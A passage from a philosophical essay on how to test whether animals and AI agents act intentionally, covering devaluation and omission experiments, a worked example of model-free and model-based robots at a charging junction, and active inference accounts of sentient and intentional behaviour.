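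Heyes and Dickinson count this as a failure of the belief test. Allen and Bekoff replied that the chicks got food on about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching the cup brings food, since people keep up many practices that work less often.

To answer this, Heyes and Dickinson examine the record of a single pigeon. The pigeon had started pecking at a small light that regularly came on before food arrived. The experimenters then cancelled the food on every trial in which the pigeon pecked. Over 40 trials, the pigeon went through the same cycle twice. Its pecking cancelled the food, so the light stopped signalling food and the pecking died away. Food then followed the light again, and the pecking came back.

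The pigeon never got food on a trial in which it pecked, and always got food when it held back. A belief that pecking brings food can't explain why the pecking revived, because the food that revived it came only when the pigeon hadn't pecked, which was evidence that pecking prevents food. A better explanation is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a signal because food has followed the signal, whether or not the response helps it get food.

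The argument is convincing for the pigeon but less clearly applies to the chicks, although some of them also relapsed after succeeding. When only the cup moved, nearly every chick at some point mastered the longest starting distance, 53.3 cm, by heading for a piece of glitter tape that marked where chick and cup would meet. Later the chicks began to turn towards the cup too early and chased it away again. Hershberger attributes this to a conflict between two goals, the tape and the cup.

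Hershberger also argues that a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and that its legs bring this about automatically through feedback. Reversing the feedback makes the chick run the wrong way, much as a thermostat with crossed wires would heat a room that was already too hot. He therefore credits the chick with an aim but denies that it can choose the means, whereas Heyes and Dickinson require a belief about the means, as does the decision-based account.

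### What a failure shows

Pigeons vary widely in how persistently they peck when pecking loses them food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) compares two sets of experiments. In the original experiments, by Williams and Williams, most pigeons kept pecking and lost a significant amount of food. In later experiments, by Sanabria and colleagues, the pigeons pecked much less persistently.

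Lesaint and colleagues reproduce both results with a simulated agent that contains two learning systems. The model-based system learns that pecking cancels the food. The other system is model-free and attaches values to objects, such as the light, that have come before food. The agent adds the two together:

value of pecking = (1 − ω) × advantage of pecking + ω × value of the light

Here ω is the weight of the model-free system, and the advantage is how much better pecking is than the best alternative according to the model-based system. Suppose the food is worth 1, so that the advantage of pecking is −1, and suppose the light has a value of 0.5. Holding back has an advantage of 0 and gains nothing from the light, so its total is 0. Lesaint and colleagues set ω at 0.9 for the persistent pigeons and 0.2 for the others, which gives:

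ω = 0.9: 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.35

ω = 0.2: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7

The first agent will usually peck and the second will usually hold back, although both have learned that they lose the food if they peck. The researchers adjusted the model by hand to match the general pattern of the results, so it shows only that this explanation is possible. The two experiments also used different procedures. In the first, a peck turned the light off, and in the second, the light stayed on for a fixed time. In the model, the procedures are the same and the whole difference in results comes from the pigeons.

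There is independent evidence that pigeons that keep pecking still register what their pecking does. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave the same birds trials with a red key, where a peck cancelled the food, and trials with a white key, where pecking made no difference. They matched the frequency of food on white-key trials to what the bird had earned with the red key. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference between the keys but kept pecking. Lesaint and colleagues also report that pigeons that could not stop pecking shifted their pecks to a second, harmless light when one was available.

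An agent may predict an outcome correctly and still not act on the prediction. Lesaint and colleagues mention an experiment in which many people found it hard to learn to earn a reward by doing nothing, as an omission test requires. Their difficulty doesn't show that they lacked beliefs or desires. Failing an omission test is evidence against an intentional explanation of one action in one setting, but it doesn't settle what else the agent can do.

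Passing the test does not show that a robot predicts outcomes. Suppose the engineers give the robot a charge on every trip unless it turns left. A robot that predicts outcomes and a model-free robot that has only learned which turn leads to a charge will both end up turning right, though the model-free one will first make some trips without a charge. An omission schedule can still detect a robot that heads for any blue box because blue boxes have always come before a charge.

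### Making the outcome worthless

Devaluation can distinguish goal-directed action from habit. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo, 2014) describes the usual procedure. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then pairs the food with a treatment that causes nausea and returns the rat to the lever. The rat will keep pressing if it acts out of habit, but not if it was pressing for the food.

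In the first experiment of this kind, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group then ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill. A comparison group received both at separate times, so those rats had no reason to connect the two. The first group came to eat fewer pellets and, when they returned to the lever, pressed it less. The lever delivered no pellets during this last stage, because otherwise the rats could have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and an agent that acts only from habit can learn that too.

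A rat may also press less because it has just been ill or has just eaten, and so does less of everything. Experimenters control for this by using two levers that deliver different foods. In one study, rats could press one lever for food pellets and another for a sucrose solution. The researchers then let them eat their fill of one of the two. Healthy rats pressed less on the lever that had delivered that food, as expected if they associated each lever with its own outcome. Rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, pressed less on both levers, so with only one lever they would have appeared to act on a predicted outcome.

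Researchers trained thirsty rats to make several responses whose outcomes differed only in flavour, which had mattered little to the rats until then. When the researchers paired one of the flavours with lithium chloride, the rats made the response for that flavour less often. In a second experiment, the researchers paired a flavour with sucrose, and the rats made the response for it more often. Since the flavours had mattered little during training, past reward for each response does not easily explain the change. The rats must have stored something about what each response produced.

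### From hunger to thirst

Experimenters can also change what an outcome is worth by changing the animal's needs. In the late 1980s, Dickinson and Dawson took rats that had worked for food while hungry and tested them while thirsty. They found that, although sucrose solution quenches thirst and dry pellets do not, the shift from hunger to thirst changed what the rats did only if they had already consumed both while thirsty.

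A rat apparently has to drink the solution while thirsty to learn that thirst has made it more valuable. Balleine found the same pattern in 1992 with rats that had learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were full. Making them hungry had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had tasted the food while hungry.

Heyes and Dickinson use the thirst experiment as a warning about their own method. Making the rats thirsty did not change what they wanted, so their behaviour stayed the same. A researcher would be wrong to conclude from this that the rats were acting out of habit, because they were still acting on what they wanted.

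### Devaluing the robot's charge

The robot at the junction can take the same test. Overnight, an engineer fills its battery by hand through a cable, so that a further charge is worth 0. Everything else is as before:

Left: 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3

Right: 1.0 × 5 − 1 = 4

The model-based robot makes this calculation when it reaches the junction, and turns right at its first choice. The model-free robot looks up its table, which still contains 6 for left and 4 for right, and turns left. It gains nothing and spends 3 units of effort. With a learning rate of 0.2, its estimate for left changes as follows:

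After one trip: 6 + 0.2 × (−3 − 6) = 4.2

After two trips: 4.2 + 0.2 × (−3 − 4.2) = 2.76

After one wasted trip, the model-free robot's estimate for turning left is 4.2, still more than the 4 for turning right, so it turns left again. After the second wasted trip it turns right, and from then on the two robots behave alike. A higher learning rate would shorten the delay, but even at a rate of 1 the model-free robot would have to make one wasted trip before its estimate could fall. The first choice is therefore the only one that distinguishes the two robots whatever the learning rate.

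But a single first choice can mislead if the robot explores. A model-free robot that tries the other route on one trip in ten will sometimes turn right by chance. Experimenters deal with this problem in rats by testing many animals. Engineers have an easier option, which is to restore the robot's memory to its state before the test and repeat the first choice as often as they like. Exploration would explain the robot turning right about 10% of the time, but not about 90%.

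That something need not be a prediction. Suppose the robot often reached the junction with a full battery during training. Its table will then have separate rows for the two situations:

| Situation | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Junction, battery low | 6 | 4 |
| Junction, battery full | −3 | 4 |

On the day of the test, the robot looks up the row for a full battery and turns right at its first choice. It behaves exactly like the model-based robot, but it learned this response from wasted trips before anyone was watching. A robot that estimates values with a neural network could do the same without any training on full batteries, if it has trained with batteries at many other levels. If turning left earned slightly less reward as the battery got fuller, the network may simply extrapolate that trend to a full battery.

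The engineers therefore need to know the robot's training history. The thirst experiment shows why that history should include receiving a charge with a full battery. A model-based robot may have learned from experience, always with a low battery, that a charge is worth 10, rather than calculating the worth from its battery gauge. A full battery would then leave the stored 10 unchanged, the robot would turn left, and the engineers would wrongly classify it as model-free. They can use the overnight cable to give the robot the experience it needs without its turning left, as long as they keep charging after the battery is full and the robot can register that it gains nothing. For a fair test, the robot must have experienced the outcome in its new condition without having tried the action in that condition.

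### The dispute with Allen and Bekoff

Allen and Bekoff made two general objections to the proposal. The first draws on W. V. Quine's view that scientists never test a hypothesis by itself. When a prediction fails, they can always keep the hypothesis and drop a background assumption. If a rat keeps pressing after a devaluation, someone who thinks the rat acts on beliefs and desires can say that it still wanted the food, or that it hadn't connected the illness with the pellets. No single experiment could therefore show that the pressing was not intentional.

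Heyes and Dickinson accept the premise. They had said in 1990 that their criteria were useful in practice but could not logically settle a case alone, and they had themselves used the thirst experiment as an example of a failed test that a change in assumptions can explain. But they think the greater danger is accepting intentional explanations too easily. People readily explain a pet's behaviour by its beliefs and desires, and with a little encouragement they will do the same for a sunflower that turns to the sun. If every failed test can be excused, such explanations can never be shown to be wrong. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that anyone who thinks beliefs and desires are real has to specify when an intentional explanation would be unacceptable.

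The second objection was that the tests take too little account of an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. This reflects a difference between disciplines. Bekoff works in cognitive ethology, which he defines as the comparative, evolutionary and ecological study of animal minds. An ethologist will want to know how a chick behaves in a farmyard before testing it in a runway where the food moves away.

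Heyes and Dickinson reply that the tests would be least informative in natural surroundings. In a farmyard, walking towards food brings it closer, so a chick that walks towards food looks rational whether it believes this or only has a fixed tendency shaped by natural selection. They argue that the rationality that counts belongs to the individual animal's psychology, not to evolution. An experimenter can tell a belief from a fixed tendency only where the usual relation between action and outcome no longer holds. This seems right, and it applies equally to a robot designed for one building.

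The objection still partly applies to the test that Hershberger's chicks failed. They had to learn that walking away from a thing brings it nearer, which has probably never been true for any chick outside a laboratory. One chick partly succeeded. It ignored the cup, faced the wall and stepped sideways until the glitter tape was directly in front of it, and it reached the food on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. But whenever it lowered its head and saw the cup retreat, it chased the cup as the other chicks did. An animal might act on beliefs about most of its actions and still be unable to override this one response. Devaluation is a fairer test in this respect because animals can also encounter food that makes them ill outside a laboratory.

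Allen (2001) later proposed a way of using such tests without treating them as definitions. Before chemists knew about atomic structure, they identified gold by its colour, density, hardness and reactivity. Defining gold by these properties would have prejudged what gold was, but they were a good way to begin sorting samples. Allen thinks researchers should compare animals and machines in the same way, revising the category of intentional states as they go. On this view, a devaluation test is one of several rough tests. This is consistent with Heyes and Dickinson's claim to practical value, but it would not meet their demand to know in advance when an intentional explanation has failed.

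### Habits that hide a goal

Many agents, including rats and people, combine habits with goal-directed control, and this complicates the verdict on a robot too. Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, describe a simulated robot that learns to find its way by sight. At each step it computes a habitual "intention" from what it has seen and a goal-directed one from what it has seen and an image of its goal. In their usage, an intention is a set of four numbers that encodes what the robot tends to do and what it predicts it will see. The robot acts on an average of the two intentions, and gives more weight to the one with the lower variance, which is the one it is more certain about:

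combined = (habit / habit variance + goal / goal variance) / (1 / habit variance + 1 / goal variance)

In a simple model of devaluation, each intention is a single number, +1 for left and −1 for right. After a full battery has made the charge worthless, habit still gives +1 and goal-directed control gives −1. If long practice has reduced the variance of the habit to 0.04, while that of the goal-directed intention is 0.25, the average weighted by inverse variance is (25 − 4) / 29, or about 0.72, and the robot turns left. If the variances are swapped, as might be right early in training, the average is −0.72 and the robot turns right, although it predicted the same outcomes both times. This matches a familiar finding that Han and colleagues set out to explain, that goal-directed actions become habitual with repetition. A failed devaluation test after long training may therefore be weak evidence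 of what the agent can predict.

This robot picks its goal at random from its remembered views of the places where it received the most reward. A full battery would not by itself change those memories, so unless something updated the rewards stored with them, the robot might plan a good route to a charger it no longer needed. It would have the belief that Heyes and Dickinson require, or something like it, without an up-to-date desire. Devaluation tests the prediction and the preference together, so we can't tell from a failure which was missing.

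### From a predicted outcome to a state about it

When an agent passes a well-designed devaluation test, the best explanation is that its choice depended on a prediction of the outcome and on the outcome's current value, which is strong evidence of purposeful choice. Heyes and Dickinson hold that such tests are also how we find out whether a state has content. A bee may have a "cognitive map" of its surroundings, and a predator may have a "search image" of its prey. Scientists can usefully read these states as being about flowers or mice. But Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could know that the states are about anything for the bee or the predator, unless they can control behaviour that makes sense given that content.

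Allen and Bekoff doubted that content must show in this way. Someone who remembers that she has an exam tomorrow may break into a sweat. Her belief about the exam causes the sweating, but she doesn't sweat in order to achieve anything, and no change in the value of an outcome would stop her. Heyes and Dickinson grant that states with content may cause such responses, but object that an observer could not distinguish them from responses caused by states without content. This is a good reason not to rely on sweating as evidence, but it doesn't establish that a state must guide rational choices to have content.

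Passing the test is evidence that a state has a particular content, but it doesn't follow that passing gives the state that content. To judge whether an action is rational given a belief, the experimenter must first specify the belief, for example that pressing causes access to pellets, and then check whether the rat's behavior fits it. A good fit supports the description but doesn't explain what makes the rat's state a belief about pellets. Verschure and colleagues say that goal-directed action is intentional in Brentano's sense and that devaluation illustrates this. But they define such action as action guided by "internally generated representations of desired action outcomes", so aboutness is already part of the definition.

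The test also doesn't determine exactly which outcome the robot predicted, just as the robot's choices didn't determine how specifically to describe its goal. A full battery makes current from any source worthless, so the robot may have predicted current from the charger or just current. Devaluing a more specific outcome can narrow this down, as the flavour experiments did for the rats. If the rats had predicted only "something to drink", spoiling one flavour would not have affected one response more than another.

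Some philosophers think such tests can never identify a definite content. They argue that we can't say a dog believes a squirrel ran up the tree, because the word "squirrel" has associations the dog lacks, such as being related to rats. Allen answers that if we knew in detail which things dogs and people can tell apart, we could state the dog's belief in human language, at some length, and cancel the associations that don't apply. The same procedure would produce a long description of the robot's prediction, recording which differences in the outcome affect its choice. Someone who thinks aboutness is more than this will still want to know why the robot's internal state is about the charger when the robot responds to the current.

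## How much prediction intentional action needs

The model-free robot drives to the charger even when its battery is full, because it doesn't predict what it will get there. On the decision-based account, it therefore doesn't turn left on purpose. Some writers think this account requires too much of an agent, while others think an agent needs more than the model-based robot has. They disagree about how much an agent has to predict and what the prediction has to do.

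### Intent without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, require the least prediction for intentional action. They argue that model-free agents can act with intent, partly because many laws depend on intent. Fraud usually involves an intent to deceive, and competition law often prohibits conduct meant to drive other companies out of business. If nobody can identify intent in an algorithm, courts can't apply these laws to what it does.

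They take their definition from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if:

1. she wants the outcome,
2. she believes that the action might bring it about, and
3. she acts because of that belief.

The definition doesn't mention planning. We could say that a model-free robot rewarded for charging wants a charge. Turning left brought it charges during training, so it learned to turn left more often, and this tendency serves as the belief. It now turns left because of that training, which meets the third condition.

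Ashton and Franklin concede that this may be "stretching belief too far", because the robot's table gives turning left a value of 6 but doesn't link it to a charge. They therefore consider another of Duff's tests, on which an agent intends an effect if, when she acts, she would regard the action as a failure without it. They suggest that a robot with value estimates might pass a version of this test based on disappointment. For example, if the robot's estimate is 6 but it gets −3 because the corridor is blocked, it registers an error of −9.

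The robot may not be disappointed about the missing charge. A successful trip with a full battery produces the same error, and a reward that a programmer typed in would prevent the error without any charge. By this test, the robot intended to get reward and was indifferent to the charge.

Ashton and Franklin's other argument compares model-free agents with people acting out of habit. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, intuitive "System 1" thinking from slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking, and a model-free agent resembles System 1. They warn that many psychologists doubt this division, but their argument relies only on the observation that people do many things on purpose without deliberating. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, gives the example of stopping at a red light. A learner driver decides to stop, while an experienced driver stops automatically.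 If an ambulance then sounds its siren behind the experienced driver, she has to decide again.

The comparison with habit relies on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who accepts that habits can be intentional, but only if the agent has a conscious intention that starts the action or consciously formed a relevant intention in the past. The driver meets this condition because she once decided to stop at red lights. A robot that learned by trial and error never made such a decision. A robot that had planned its route with a world model, then stored the result to save time, would be a closer match. The comparison therefore works best for agents that made predictions in the past.

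Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained it. Suppose one robot learned to turn left for a charge, and another learned in a different building to turn left for a parcel of the same worth. Their tables could be identical, and they would then behave identically at the same junction until they had new experiences. Their training would explain how each came to turn left, but crediting them with different intentions would not help anyone predict what they do next. The legal argument doesn't justify crediting them with different intentions either. It gives courts a reason to hold someone responsible for what a robot does, which they could do even if the robot had no aim.

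### Searching forward

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, assumes that agency comes in a range of forms. Artificial reinforcement learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Butlin thinks we may reasonably say that systems that use a model of the environment for forward search can also act for reasons.

In forward search, an agent starts from its present state, predicts where each available action would lead, and then does the same from each predicted state. At the junction, the model-based robot's search might include going back for the parcel if the charger's corridor turns out to be blocked. Suppose the return trip to the junction costs nothing. A blocked trip would then be worth −3 + 5 − 1 = 1, so the whole plan is worth:

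0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.4

The robot may never have made that detour. It calculates the figure from facts it learned separately, and if any of them changed, the figure would change too. An engineer can explain why the robot turned left by citing the facts that counted for and against doing so. This makes it natural to speak of reasons, although people can also ask whether their reasons are good ones. The robot can correct its estimate that the corridor is open nine times in ten, but it cannot ask whether a charge should be worth 10.

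*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes a stricter definition, on which the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. The model-free robot isn't an agent on that definition. Butlin's range of forms seems more useful, because a robot that learns which turning brings more reward differs from a stone even if it never predicts an outcome.

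### Expectations that do not guide the choice

An agent might also predict an outcome without choosing an action because of that prediction. Castelfranchi describes an anticipatory classifier, which pairs a condition with an action and an expected result. A robot using one might contain the rule "at the junction with a low battery, turn left and expect current". The condition triggers the turn. The expectation matters only afterwards, when the rule grows stronger if current flows and weaker if it doesn't.

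In Castelfranchi's view, a true goal works in the opposite direction. The agent begins with a representation of how things should be, compares it with how they are, and looks for an action if the two don't match. He takes this model from a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, in which someone hammering a nail compares it with a mental image of the nail driven in. A robot with such a goal would compare its battery level with a full charge and, if the two differed, look for a way to recharge. If the battery were already full, the robot would have no reason to turn left.

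The classifier robot is an intermediate case between the two robots at the junction. It predicts current, so it can detect that current in particular is missing, which the model-free robot can't do. It does better on Duff's test of failure, but it doesn't meet his third condition, because its expectation of current doesn't make it turn left. It could also fail a devaluation test, since making current worthless wouldn't change the condition that triggers the turn. Prediction therefore isn't enough for purposeful choice unless it helps to select the action.

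Castelfranchi thinks people often mistake expectations of this kind for goals. Someone who behaves decently may expect to feel guilty otherwise, and relief from guilt may reinforce her behaviour, but her goal is usually to be decent, not to avoid guilt. He also thinks a goal counts as an intention only if the agent has chosen it over competing goals, believes she can achieve it or at least try to, makes it consistent with her other intentions, and commits herself to it. An intention to be in Naples tomorrow also includes some plan, such as taking a train.

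The robot at the junction compares two routes but keeps no commitment to the one it chooses, so it lacks much of what Castelfranchi means by an intention, even if it has a goal. But he allows automatic behaviour to carry out an intention. Someone who intends to open a door doesn't separately intend to bend each finger. A robot could likewise pursue a goal through a series of learned habits.

### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

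The most demanding account comes from active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In this theory, an agent acts to avoid surprising observations, which are those its own model of the world makes improbable. The model gives high probability to the observations the agent prefers, so a preference for charging becomes a kind of expectation of being charged.

Friston and colleagues base their three kinds of behaviour on this theory. In the middle kind, which they call *sentient*, the agent plans based on the sensory consequences of its actions. They suggest that insects might be capable of this. In intentional behaviour, the intended end state is a *latent state*, a condition of the world that the agent can't observe directly and has to infer.

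A sentient agent in this sense scores each action by its *expected free energy*, G, and a lower score is better. The score has two main parts. *Risk* is how far the observations the agent predicts differ from those it prefers. *Ambiguity* is how uncertain its observations would be even if it knew which state the world was in. A fuller version of the formula also lowers G for actions that would teach the agent something. The rule for choosing is:

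probability of an action ∝ exp(−G)

Suppose the robot can observe current, a parcel or nothing, and its preferences give these probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Going left leads to current nine times in ten and to nothing otherwise, and going right always leads to a parcel. Ignoring effort, and assuming that the robot's sensors are perfect, there is no ambiguity and G is just the risk:

Left: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.30

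Right: 1 × ln(1/0.25) ≈ 1.39

The robot will go left about 75% of the time. Suppose the gauge that measures charging current develops a fault and shows nothing on a random half of the robot's visits to the charger, although the battery still charges normally. The robot then predicts only a 45% chance of observing current if it goes left. The risk of going left rises to 1.12, and ambiguity adds 0.9 × ln 2, or about 0.62, for a total of 1.74. The robot now goes left only about 41% of the time, even though the charger works as well as before, because its preference is for observing current.

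An intentional agent has an intended state as well, and a second term, H, penalises actions that would take it off the path to that state:

probability of an action ∝ exp(−G − H)

If the robot's intended state is being connected to the charger, and the penalty for any state off the path is 5, then turning right incurs the whole penalty. Turning left incurs a tenth of it, because the corridor is blocked one time in ten:

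Left: 1.74 + 0.5 = 2.24

Right: 1.39 + 5 = 6.39

The robot goes left about 98% of the time, despite the faulty gauge.

To calculate H, the agent plans backwards from the intended state. Suppose the charger is now further away, so that the robot has to go from the junction into a corridor, then to a doorway and then to the charger. To the right is a parcel room with no other exit. The procedure is:

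1. Mark the charger.
2. Mark every place from which the robot could reach a marked place in one move. This adds the doorway.
3. Repeat until the robot's own position is marked. The next round adds the corridor, and the one after that adds the junction.
4. Penalise any move to a place that was still unmarked one round earlier.

The corridor was already marked and the parcel room was not, so the robot turns left. This is quick to compute because each place is either marked or unmarked, and a move counts as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold. But the marking treats a corridor that is usually open the same as one that is usually blocked, provided the probability of getting through each exceeds the threshold. Friston and colleagues say their method suits only agents that have precise goals and know precisely how one state leads to another.

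They conclude that a baby cannot, by definition, act intentionally, because it has no precise model of latent states. This would be hard to accept as an account of the ordinary idea of purpose, since a baby that reaches for a rattle seems to want it. The category of reactive behaviour is also surprisingly broad. It includes not only Q-learning but also a method that compares anticipated states with preferred ones when the agent already knows its current state. The model-based robot at the junction does something very similar, so it might count as reactive even though it would pass a devaluation test.

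### The neurons that played Pong

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues, including Friston, reported that neurons growing in a dish had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Electrodes stimulated some of the cells according to the positions of the ball and the paddle, and signals from other cells moved the paddle. Nobody knows what rewards a dish of neurons, so the experimenters relied on the prediction that the neurons would avoid unpredictable input. If the neurons missed the ball, the experimenters might deliver random noise. Short rallies typically appeared after a few minutes.

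Friston and colleagues, including Kagan, simulated this experiment. The game took place in a box 5 units wide and 6 high, and the agent received an on-or-off signal for each of the 30 positions. Its model had 40 latent states that followed one another in a cycle. The agent could move the paddle, but its model didn't initially include this ability, and it had no preference for hitting the ball. Whenever it missed, all its inputs became random.

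The agent missed every ball for the first 150 time steps. It then began to make rallies of one to seven hits within a session of 512 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time. It had learned that certain states led to unpredictable signals, and it moved the paddle to avoid those states. In a wider, lower box (8 by 4), learning took about twice as long and rallies reached only four hits, because the agent had to start moving the paddle earlier than it could plan for.

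The researchers then made hitting the ball an intended state and had the agent plan backwards from it. In the harder game, the agent produced rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently by about three minutes. The living cultures had never played like this, so the researchers suggest that the cultures' behaviour was sentient but not intentional.

Fuat Balci and colleagues had already disputed the word "sentient" in a 2023 response to what they called "claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish". The word usually implies feeling. Butlin's *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* defines sentience as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. An agent could avoid unpredictable signals without feeling anything. Friston and colleagues rely here on their caveat that they use such words only in a narrow, mathematical sense.

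*Active Inference and Intentional Behavior* (Buckley, Friston and colleagues, 2025) is also worded more cautiously than its 2023 preprint. The preprint began by saying that recent theory suggests sentient behaviour is an emergent property of neuronal networks. The journal version says that "key definitions" of such behaviour "may arise" in this way.

Even in the narrow sense, the evidence that the cultures were sentient is indirect. The simulated agent, which predicted what it would sense, produced short rallies, and so did the neurons. But machines had learned to play games like Pong years earlier by deep Q-learning, which Friston and colleagues class as reactive. An observer who saw only the rallies could not tell whether the neurons were predicting anything.

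### Whether reinforcement learning could do the same

Friston and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning can explain neither sentient nor intentional behaviour. Two further simulations help to test this.

In a simulated maze with 100 locations, the agent could sense only whether its square was white or black, and it preferred white. It explored for 256 steps, visiting every location before returning to any, because it expected to learn the most from unvisited squares. It then received a distant location as its intended state. With a weak preference for white squares, it took a shortcut across one black square. With a strong one, it reached the target in about 20 steps without touching a black square.

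The other simulation used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves pieces between towers to reach a target arrangement. This version had four balls, three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem. One preferred to see the target arrangement and looked one move ahead, and it solved problems of up to four moves but failed at anything longer. The other planned backwards from the target and solved every problem, including some that required eight moves or more.

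The second agent's success doesn't depend on avoiding rewards. A reinforcement learning agent with a model could treat the charger as worth 1 and reduce this by a tenth for each move away from it. In the building with the longer corridor, the values would be:

| Place | Moves to the charger | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Charger | 0 | 1 |
| Doorway | 1 | 0.9 |
| Corridor | 2 | 0.81 |
| Junction | 3 | 0.73 |
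| Parcel room | 4 | 0.66 |

At the junction, the agent would compare 0.81 for the corridor with 0.66 for the parcel room and turn left, as the agent that planned backwards did. The same calculation would work for the 360 arrangements of the puzzle. Both methods come from dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s and which Friston and colleagues acknowledge as a source. Their puzzle therefore shows that planning backwards from a goal works better than looking one move ahead, which is also true in reinforcement learning.

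Part of the disagreement arises because they repeatedly contrast their agents' inference under a learned model with a stored mapping from states to actions, and such a mapping describes only model-free learning. Daw's *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search* discusses reinforcement learning algorithms that plan by searching, for example by exploring routes through a cognitive map. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) even describes action selection in reinforcement learning as maximising expected reward "in light of a predictive world model".

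Friston and colleagues mention model-based reinforcement learning, but object that it still defines goals by a reward function. This difference from active inference is smaller than it sounds, because active inference also gives outcomes values. *Hierarchical Active Inference* explains that an outcome's value corresponds to the logarithm of its prior probability. The robot's preferences of 0.7 for current and 0.05 for nothing make current more valuable by ln(0.7/0.05), or about 2.6, and a designer could write this into a reward function.

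Ambiguity is harder to translate because it depends on what the agent's model can predict, whereas a reward usually depends on what happens in the world. The first Pong simulation is therefore the most interesting of the set, because the agent learned to hit the ball without any preference for hitting it. But a designer could reward an agent for reducing its uncertainty, and the preprint cites a 2012 paper by Susanne Still and Doina Precup on curiosity-driven reinforcement learning. The claim about reinforcement learning holds for model-free agents with fixed rewards but is too strong for the field as a whole.

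### From a predicted sensation to its cause

When an agent uses predictions to help choose its actions, new information about an outcome can change its choice at once, as in devaluation. Prediction also makes an agent easier to instruct. Ashton and Franklin admit that nobody can ask a model-free agent not to intend something. They describe a safety device called a shield, which often has its own model of the world and uses it to block actions that would break a rule.

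None of this requires the agent to represent what causes its sensations. The robot with the faulty gauge avoided a working charger because it preferred a particular gauge reading. If the gauge instead stuck at "current flowing" wherever the robot went, and the robot learned to expect this, the parcel room would satisfy that preference just as the charger would. A prediction about a reading can be wrong only about that reading.

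Giving the robot intended latent states seems to be an improvement, because it then aims at a condition of the world and uses the gauge only as evidence. Friston and colleagues treat having such aims as what distinguishes intentional behaviour. But their sentient agents also have latent states. In the Pong simulation, these began as 40 unlabelled positions in a cycle. The agent learned which signals went with each position, and the researchers specified that some of them were hits. They say the untrained model could in principle have fitted any world with a limited number of regularly repeating states.

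A latent state may therefore track the charger, or only whatever produces the charger's usual readings. Bickhard's account left the same uncertainty, since a bare live cable would work as well as a charger. The rules for choosing with G and H don't resolve it, because they give the same action in both cases.

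## Acting towards absent objects and under one description

A thought can be about something that does not exist, and it presents its object in one way rather than another. Either feature of aboutness could affect what a robot does, so engineers could test for both. Choices matter here only as evidence of aboutness.

### Chisholm's marks

Chisholm restated both features as marks of the sentences that report mental states. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" doesn't imply that there are honest men or that there are none, whereas "Diogenes met an honest man" implies that there was at least one. Chisholm gave a matching mark for whole clauses. For example, "James believes that there are tigers in India" leaves open whether there are any.

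His other mark is that these sentences do not allow free substitution of one name for another, as with Ava's belief about Hesperus.

Quine's sentence about the number of planets shows that these marks don't define the mental. They are also features of sentences, and an engineer can write "the robot is looking for the charger" about any machine. To apply them to robots, we have to say what a robot would do if the engineer's sentence were true, and how that would differ from just driving to the end of the left corridor.

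### Removing the charger

Suppose the engineers take the charger out of the building overnight and leave the left corridor clear. The model-free robot turns left, gets no current and loses 3. After a few such trips it turns right, just as it would if something had blocked the corridor. Nothing in its table concerns the charger, so the robot cannot look for it.

Another robot might store the charger's coordinates and drive to them. It would complete its task by stopping at the empty spot, because its target was a place and the place still exists.

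A model-based robot can do better if its world model records where things are separately from how to reach them. Suppose it sees bare floor at the end of the corridor. According to its model, it is three times as likely that someone moved the charger to the workshop as that someone took it out of the building. Reaching the workshop costs another 2 units of effort:

Probability that the charger is in the workshop: 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75

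Value of going there: 0.75 × 10 − 2 = 5.5

Fetching the parcel is worth only 4, so the robot goes on to the workshop, although it has never found a charger there. If it finds one, it docks and stops searching. If there is no charger there either, further searching has no value, so the robot fetches the parcel.

Searching for a moved charger does not by itself show that a robot has states about the charger. A robot with two rules, to wander when no current flows and to stop when it does, would also find the charger eventually, and none of its states need be about chargers. A robot that plans its search responds differently to information. If both robots see someone lock the workshop, the planner changes its route at once, while the wanderer may still run into the door. The planner also skips rooms it has just checked.

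Quine noted in 1956 that someone who wants a sloop may want a particular boat, or may just want to have one, no matter which. A robot that stops at any charger wants a charger in the second sense. If it passed a new charger and kept searching for its old one, it would be looking for a particular object.

In this test the charger still exists somewhere outside the building. To test for an object that never existed, the engineers could add to the robot's map a second charger that nobody ever built. The robot would plan a route to it and search around the marked spot just as it would for a real one. This is as close as behaviour can come to Chisholm's mark of existence.

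### Predictions that never come true

A world model may seem to meet this demand without any search. On each trip, the model-based robot predicts what would happen on both routes but takes only one. When it goes left, it never encounters the parcel it predicted on the right, yet that prediction affected its choice.

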